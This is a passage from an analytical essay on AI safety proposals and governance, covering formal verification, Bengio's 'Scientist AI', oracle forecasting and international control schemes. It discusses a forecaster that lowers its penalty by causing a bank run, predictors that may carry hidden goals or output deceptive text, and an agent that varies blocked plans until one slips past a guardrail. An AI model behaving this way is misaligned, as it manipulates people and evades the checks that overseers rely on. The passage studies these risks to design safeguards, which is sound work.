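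Some of the circuit designs raise a milder version of this problem. Elliptic-curve arithmetic is the core of a known quantum attack on much of today's encryption, so a circuit that does this arithmetic with fewer resources makes the attack slightly more practical. Developers who rely on checked answers therefore also need someone to screen the questions, preferably before the search begins, because the search itself may produce a dangerous answer.

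### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of checking to systems that act in the world by combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, which holds if the world model is right.

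For example, an AI system might design a program to balance an electricity grid. The world model would contain the physics of power lines, along with probabilities for demand and equipment failures. The specification might limit the chance of a major blackout to one in a million each year. Operators would install the program only if it came with a proof that it met the limit, so they wouldn't have to trust the AI that designed it.

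Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The plan was to have advanced AI help experts write the models and specifications, and to try the method in fields such as energy and healthcare.

AI's progress in mathematics should make the verifier much easier to build, because a verifier also finds and checks proofs. The world model and the specification are harder to build. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols. Nobody has complete rules or measurements for a human body or a city, so a proof about a model of either may not hold for the real body or city.

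This has happened even with computers, which are far simpler than bodies or cities. The operating system kernel seL4 has had a machine-checked proof of correctness since 2009. The proof assumed that the processor would behave as its makers described, and it did not cover timing. In 2018 researchers announced that many processors leak secrets through small differences in timing.

Suppose the grid's proof is valid, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something that would raise the yearly risk of a blackout to 10%. The overall yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the proven limit, and almost all of it comes from the gap in the model. Operators could reduce this risk by monitoring the grid and switching to a simple backup program when measurements stop matching the model, if they have time.

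A specification can fail in a similar way. A program might keep the grid running by cutting off a hospital, because the designers mentioned blackouts but not hospitals. They could add a rule about hospitals, but nobody knows how to write "no serious harm" as a formula that covers everything people care about. Guarantees of this kind therefore look realistic for software, chips and machines with a narrow job, but much less so for an AI system that advises a government or runs a company.

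### AI that predicts and explains

Many important questions have no quick check. If an AI system predicts that a drug will damage some patients' livers in ten years, people must decide whether to believe it long before they can find out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" for such questions. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals in the outside world and no means of acting there.

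The probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ its weight before the data × the probability it gave to the data

Simpler theories start with more weight. Suppose one theory of the drug has a weight of 90% and gives each patient a 1% chance of liver damage, while another has a weight of 10% and gives a 40% chance. The combined estimate is 4.9%. If five patients then take the drug long enough for damage to appear, and none does, the weight of the second theory falls from 10% to about 0.9%. A system that used only the leading theory would have reported 1% from the start, omitting the more serious possibility.

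A Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence of what its writer claimed and estimate separately whether the claim was true, whereas a language model imitates people's mistakes and lies. Bengio and his colleagues hope a Scientist AI could speed up science and help researchers study whether anyone can build safe agents.

It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the harm from each action another AI system proposes and blocking the dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues suggest using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than averaging across theories. In the drug example, the guardrail would assume a 40% risk until the evidence made the second theory implausible. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real risk can't be higher than the guardrail assumes. But the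 guardrail would also block many harmless actions while there was little evidence.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build such a system. It started with about $30 million, while Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027 are more than 2,000 times that amount. The 2025 paper is a research plan, not a test of a working system. The hardest technical step is calculating the weights, because there are far too many possible theories to consider each one. A neural network would have to approximate the result.

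### Predictions that change what happens

Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose a sound bank has only a 2% chance of a run if forecasters expect it to survive. If a trusted AI system publicly forecasts a run, however, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99.9%. A forecast of either 2% or 99.9% would therefore be accurate if published.

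Developers often penalise forecasters according to their log-perplexity, the measure OpenAI uses for language models. The average penalty would be about 0.098 for the 2% forecast and 0.008 for the 99.9% forecast. A system that learned from the results of its published forecasts would therefore receive a lower penalty by causing the bank run, even though nobody had given it the goal of harming banks.

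Bengio and his colleagues would avoid this by training the system on existing data, so that it got no reward for influencing events. Developers would still have to decide which of the two accurate forecasts it should give. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Developers could hide a small random share of the forecasts and score only those. The system would then forecast 2% for the bank.

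This removes the reward for manipulation, but the AI then predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, while people want to know what will happen once they have seen it. A traffic forecast made on the assumption that nobody will see it may be wrong once drivers read it and change their routes. The bank's regulator could instead ask how likely a run would be after each possible announcement, so that the regulator, not the AI, chooses which one to make. Developers also have to watch what they later add to the training data. If a new version learns from events that earlier forecasts helped to cause, forecasts that influence events could start to look unusually accurate.

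### Whether a predictor could have hidden goals

Bengio and his colleagues argue that a Scientist AI would have little room for a hidden goal, because the data and the starting weights determine a single correct probability for each question. A system that skewed its answers to gain influence would be making errors that more training should reduce. By contrast, an agent that maximises an imperfect reward may become more dangerous as training continues.

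This is a good reason to prefer training for accuracy over training for results, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Training shows developers only how a system behaves on the questions they ask. A network could give correct probabilities on all of those and wrong ones on a rare type of question, such as whether to give AI more control over a laboratory. If the answer concerned events ten years away, nobody could discover the error in time to correct it. Excellent prediction may also require searching for good explanations, and Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 account of how training could produce a network that searches for ways to meet its own objective would apply there too.

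A predictor can also produce text that serves someone else's goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model to predict a research paper from the future. If the model assigns a high probability to AI systems writing most papers by then, it may predict what a deceptive AI would write. People would then receive a deceptive paper even though the predictor was honest and had no aims. A Scientist AI should be safer than a language model here, because it would be asked whether a method works rather than how a paper about it would read.

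### Turning predictions into actions

As with bounded services, a short program could turn a predictor into an agent. It could generate 1,000 plans for making money, ask the system how much each would earn, and carry out the one with the highest prediction. If the program asks only about money, that plan may involve fraud, even if the system predicts honestly. Companies would also have the economic reason Branwen describes to remove the person who reads each prediction.

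A provider could refuse to answer such questions or limit how many a customer can ask. It could also require agents built on the predictor to use the guardrail, but an agent that keeps changing a blocked plan is searching for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 and the misses are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Making the agent stop after three refusals and wait for a person cuts that chance to about 0.3%. In practice, variants of one plan are likely to share whatever the guardrail overlooks, so the person also needs to find out what the agent was trying to do before letting it continue.

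## Who would govern the transition to superintelligent-level systems

A developer in a race may gain by leaving out a guardrail or cutting short a waiting period, so someone else needs the authority to require such safeguards. Some proposals give that authority to regulators, and others to a single international project that would do all the most advanced work. Still others rely on rival states threatening to sabotage each other, or on many people building defences and sharing the gains.

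| Design | Who may build | Who checks | Who can stop the work | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated competition | Any company that follows the rules | Regulators and outside auditors | A regulator or a court | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| One international project | Only the project | Member states check one another | The project and its members | Prosecution for companies, export controls for states |
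| Deterrence by sabotage | Any state, until a rival feels threatened | Spies, and perhaps inspectors | Any rival able to attack | Sabotage of its data centres |
| Defence and shared gains | Almost anyone | Customers, insurers and courts | Usually nobody | Lawsuits over any harm |

### Regulated competition among companies

Most AI policy assumes that companies will build advanced AI and governments will set the conditions. Amodei's proposed law is a strict version of this approach. The approach is attractive mainly because no single body controls the technology. Customers can leave a company whose models misbehave, worried researchers can move to a competitor, and a flaw in one company's methods won't necessarily affect all the others. Governments also have long experience licensing drugs, aircraft and banks.

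But a regulated company still has to compete. Homeland Security Newswire gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid because it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration regulated Boeing, but it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate its work to the companies it oversees, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

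National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to address this with a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly enough that reaching superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. This would keep the benefits of having several developers, but it would be harder to verify than a complete halt, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre is idle than that work there is progressing at the agreed speed.

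### One international project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that MIRI later chose for its ban. The states would also check one another's compliance and track AI chips. Countries that stayed out or cheated would lose access to the chips and the equipment that makes them.

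The project would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would move on to slightly stronger models; otherwise, it would stop and wait for better methods. Its first products would be specialised scientific tools like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members would share the results, which cost almost nothing to copy.

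The best argument for a monopoly is that it removes the race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams skimp on safety because a rival might otherwise win. A lone team can take every precaution, and abandon a worrying training run, without falling behind.

However, whoever controlled the project would control the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist them with. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join but would restrict access to the most advanced research. They don't explain how members would vote or how they could remove a director who abused the position. The promise to share the benefits would also be hard to enforce against the only organisation with a superintelligent-level system.

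Security is another weak point, since one theft could give an outsider the best model in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs, stayed secret for years even though about 130,000 people worked on it. The public didn't know about the project, but Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the bomb.

They also suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might do better research than a single one, because it could try more approaches. But a network would give thieves more targets. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a decade would be 18% with one laboratory and 84% with nine.

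*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a way to limit the concentration of power. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities, but member states would keep their own means of stopping it, from shared off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. If any one of five members could switch the project off, each could threaten to do so to extract concessions. Requiring three of the five to agree would make such blackmail harder, but it would also let three members who had captured the project keep it running against the wishes of the other two.

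Miotti has since put more weight on prohibition. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three colleagues, would ban superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI that improves AI. Governments would use the time to set up international institutions, and only then develop transformative AI under those institutions' supervision. Miotti discussed the plan on the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. In Persuasion in 2026, he argued simply for an international prohibition, because he saw no technical solution that would keep people in control. Putting the ban first makes sense, since a joint project that began before its members had agreed on controls might become another competitor.

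### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They doubt that great powers would rely on a voluntary halt or tolerate a rival's monopoly. They call their alternative "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

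In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises the reasoning behind mutual sabotage before criticising it. The first country to build superintelligence could use it to improve its cyberattacks, weapons and military strategy, and might then be able to defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. If it lost control of the system instead, its rivals would suffer too. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because every country knows this, in theory none attempts it.

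Sabotage could start with spies finding out what the other side was doing. Hackers or insiders might then spoil a training run without revealing who was responsible. If this failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and accepting inspections. Governments might also share off-switches.

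One objection to a voluntary halt is that no country could be sure its rivals had stopped. A national crash programme would need enormous data centres, which would be visible from space and invite attack. Deterrence requires neither trust nor a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would tolerate a rival gaining an overwhelming advantage, so the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone plans for it. This is the best reason to take the proposal seriously, since planned limits on sabotage are safer than improvised attacks.

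It is much less clear that the threat would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. Unlike a missile launch, a new training method may leave no trace outside the company that invented it.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in a given year there is a 2% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Spies would detect 90% of real bids, but they would also raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no bid. The chance that an alarm is real is then

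(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 27%

If sabotage would work, and losing to a superintelligent rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict sabotage might start, then sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance that the targeted project is a threat is above 10%. A government that reasoned this way would attack after every alarm, and nearly three quarters of its attacks would hit projects that were no threat.

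The trigger is also vague, because AI companies are handing research over to their models gradually and there may be no particular day when ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that rivals must be able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI, which makes the vagueness a bigger problem. Bombing a data centre after training has finished would not erase copies of the model stored elsewhere.

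Another objection to deterrence is that the prize is too tempting. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* treats the reward for winning as potentially infinite, so trying to win is always better than holding back. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because an infinite reward would justify any gamble. If the reward is finite, deterrence can work. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of finishing undetected and loses 10 points if it is sabotaged. The attempt is then worthwhile only if dominance is worth more than 190 points. If the country thinks its chance is 20%, the threshold drops to 40 points. A government that overestimated its secrecy could therefore be impossible to deter.

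Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to give way to a slow joint programme that several states supervise, with very little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. Such a programme would need many of the same institutions as MAGIC, so deterrence might allow time to negotiate over them but can't replace them.

### Defensive development and shared gains

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid both a world authority and a race for dominance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up the development of technologies that make defence easier than attack. Examples include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that is harder to hack, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. Many groups could work on these technologies without anyone's permission, and the technologies would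 be useful even if nobody built superintelligence.

Buterin accepts that defences might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested making people who develop or use AI liable for the harm it does and, if that wasn't enough, slowing AI worldwide. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. The permission would apply to all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. He imagined cutting the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. This would give his design a way to stop dangerous work, but manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into the chips years before anyone needed it.

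In his later policy writing, Drexler explains why rivals might prefer to share the gains from AI. He calls futures in which nearly everyone ends up much better off "Paretotopia". Suppose AI makes the world 1,000 times richer. Two equal powers that share the gains each become 1,000 times richer, or about ten doublings. A power that seized everything would become 2,000 times richer, only one more doubling. If each doubling is worth the same, and a failed attempt would leave the attacker no richer than before, seizing everything makes sense only if the chance of success is above about 91%.

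This argument is strong if governments mainly want wealth. But they also worry about relative power, because a country that becomes 1,000 times richer can still lose a war to a stronger one. Drexler hopes the same productive capacity would let states build defences that their rivals could inspect. The idea works best for plainly defensive equipment, such as air filters, and worst for AI models, because a model that can repair software can also use those skills to attack it.

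Recent attacks suggest that defenders are already behind. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Such counts depend on how well officials can recognise AI's involvement. An attack that month, which officials were still investigating, forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

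Sharing also requires bargaining power, which most countries lack. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. The article, by Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, suggests that smaller countries pool their computers and researchers in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. This could earn them a role in checking others' models, even if they never built the best ones.

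### What exists in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of regulated competition. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the largest models, which the law generally takes to mean those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market.

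The Act therefore settles who checks models, who can stop a release and what happens to companies that break the rules, while leaving almost anyone free to build. But an order to withdraw a model in Europe doesn't stop anyone from training one in California. The fines may also be too small to change how companies race. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most $1.5 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic has already committed to spend.

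In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in September on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord addresses who checks the companies, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), so no court can stop a company that ignores the auditor.

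State laws are enforceable but focus on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and describe how they use outside evaluators, though it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Neither law creates an agency that approves training runs.

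The federal government has more power than the accord suggests. Persuasion reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both. So officials can already halt the use of a model on security grounds, but export controls are a clumsy way to do it and don't stop the company from training the next one.

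There is much less between governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

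Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne mentions no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place or the presidents' conversation replaced it. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

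The warning channel could be valuable, because a quick explanation of an accident might prevent a false alarm from leading to sabotage. But none of this settles who may build superintelligence or who could stop it, and the United States and China remain competitors. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

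Britain has proposed a broader agreement among the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Burnham called for this "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts should check how well the risks are managed. AI should also serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish draft standards before the Miami summit.

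The compact would assign responsibility for checks, but the proposal does not yet name a body that could stop a company or a penalty for a country that refuses. Burnham hopes to have it signed at a summit in November 2027 but admits that the world can't wait until then to act. American support is doubtful because Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

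### How a restriction would end

A restriction with no agreed way to end could become permanent by accident, or collapse when people lose patience with it. The best-known condition for lifting one is in a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including political opponents such as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

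The wording is simple enough to unite such people, but it leaves out how to measure consensus. Suppose 90% of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other 10% put it at 50%. Nine out of ten would call the technology safe, yet the average estimate would be about 5%. A workable condition would need to state both how much risk is acceptable and how many experts must agree. It would also need to define the public, because one country's voters might approve a project that could kill people in every other country.

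A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a similar burden of proof for AI developers, who would have to provide positive evidence of safety.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer's argument that its AI is safe would have to change as AI improved. The developer of a weak model can show that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. With a stronger model, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. If a system were too advanced for people to assess, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had already earned trust.

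A safety case is much harder to make before training than before release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist or reliably predict what it will be able to do. A regulator could approve training in stages, requiring the company to stop at agreed points, test the partly trained model and revise its safety case.

Even a long safety case can be worthless if nobody examines it properly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case, finished shortly before, had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. AI companies could make a similar mistake by treating several years without a catastrophe as proof that the next, much stronger model will be safe.

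OpenAI and Amodei would instead lift restrictions one step at a time as safety improves. Developers would learn from each step before taking the next, and nobody would have to decide today whether superintelligence will ever be safe. But small risks add up, even if no single step looks reckless. If each of 20 steps carried a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the total risk would be about 18%. To keep the total below 1%, the risk at each step could be no more than about 0.05%. Regulators should therefore set a limit on the total risk before approving the first step, and use safety cases to decide how much of that limit each step would use.

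### Who would decide that AI is safe enough

Britain's AI Security Institute is one body that could judge the evidence. In its letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times, the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. By that assessment, the scientific part of the 2025 statement's condition is far from met. The American equivalent has a budget of about $10 million a year, one eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press.

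A national institute also has conflicts of interest, since its government may want domestic companies to beat foreign competitors, and the institute may depend on those companies for access to models. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that the most important evidence can easily stay private. An international panel would be more credible if its members came from several countries, could examine unreleased models without asking permission, and had the right to publish their disagreements.

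Such a panel could estimate the risk but would have no special authority to decide that people should accept it. Whether the possible cures are worth a 1% chance of extinction is a political question, and elected governments are better placed to answer it than scientists or company executives. Countries without AI companies should have a say too, because they would face the same danger.

The voting rule could matter as much as the choice of judges. The council in MIRI's draft treaty acts only when all its members agree, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. If the limits expired unless every member voted to renew them, either country could end them by refusing. People who fear extinction most will prefer limits that stay in force by default, while those who fear permanent surveillance or a lasting ban will prefer an expiry date. Governments could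 keep the limits by default and require the panel to publish each year what evidence is still missing. Developers would then know what they had to show, and the public could see whether the standard had changed.
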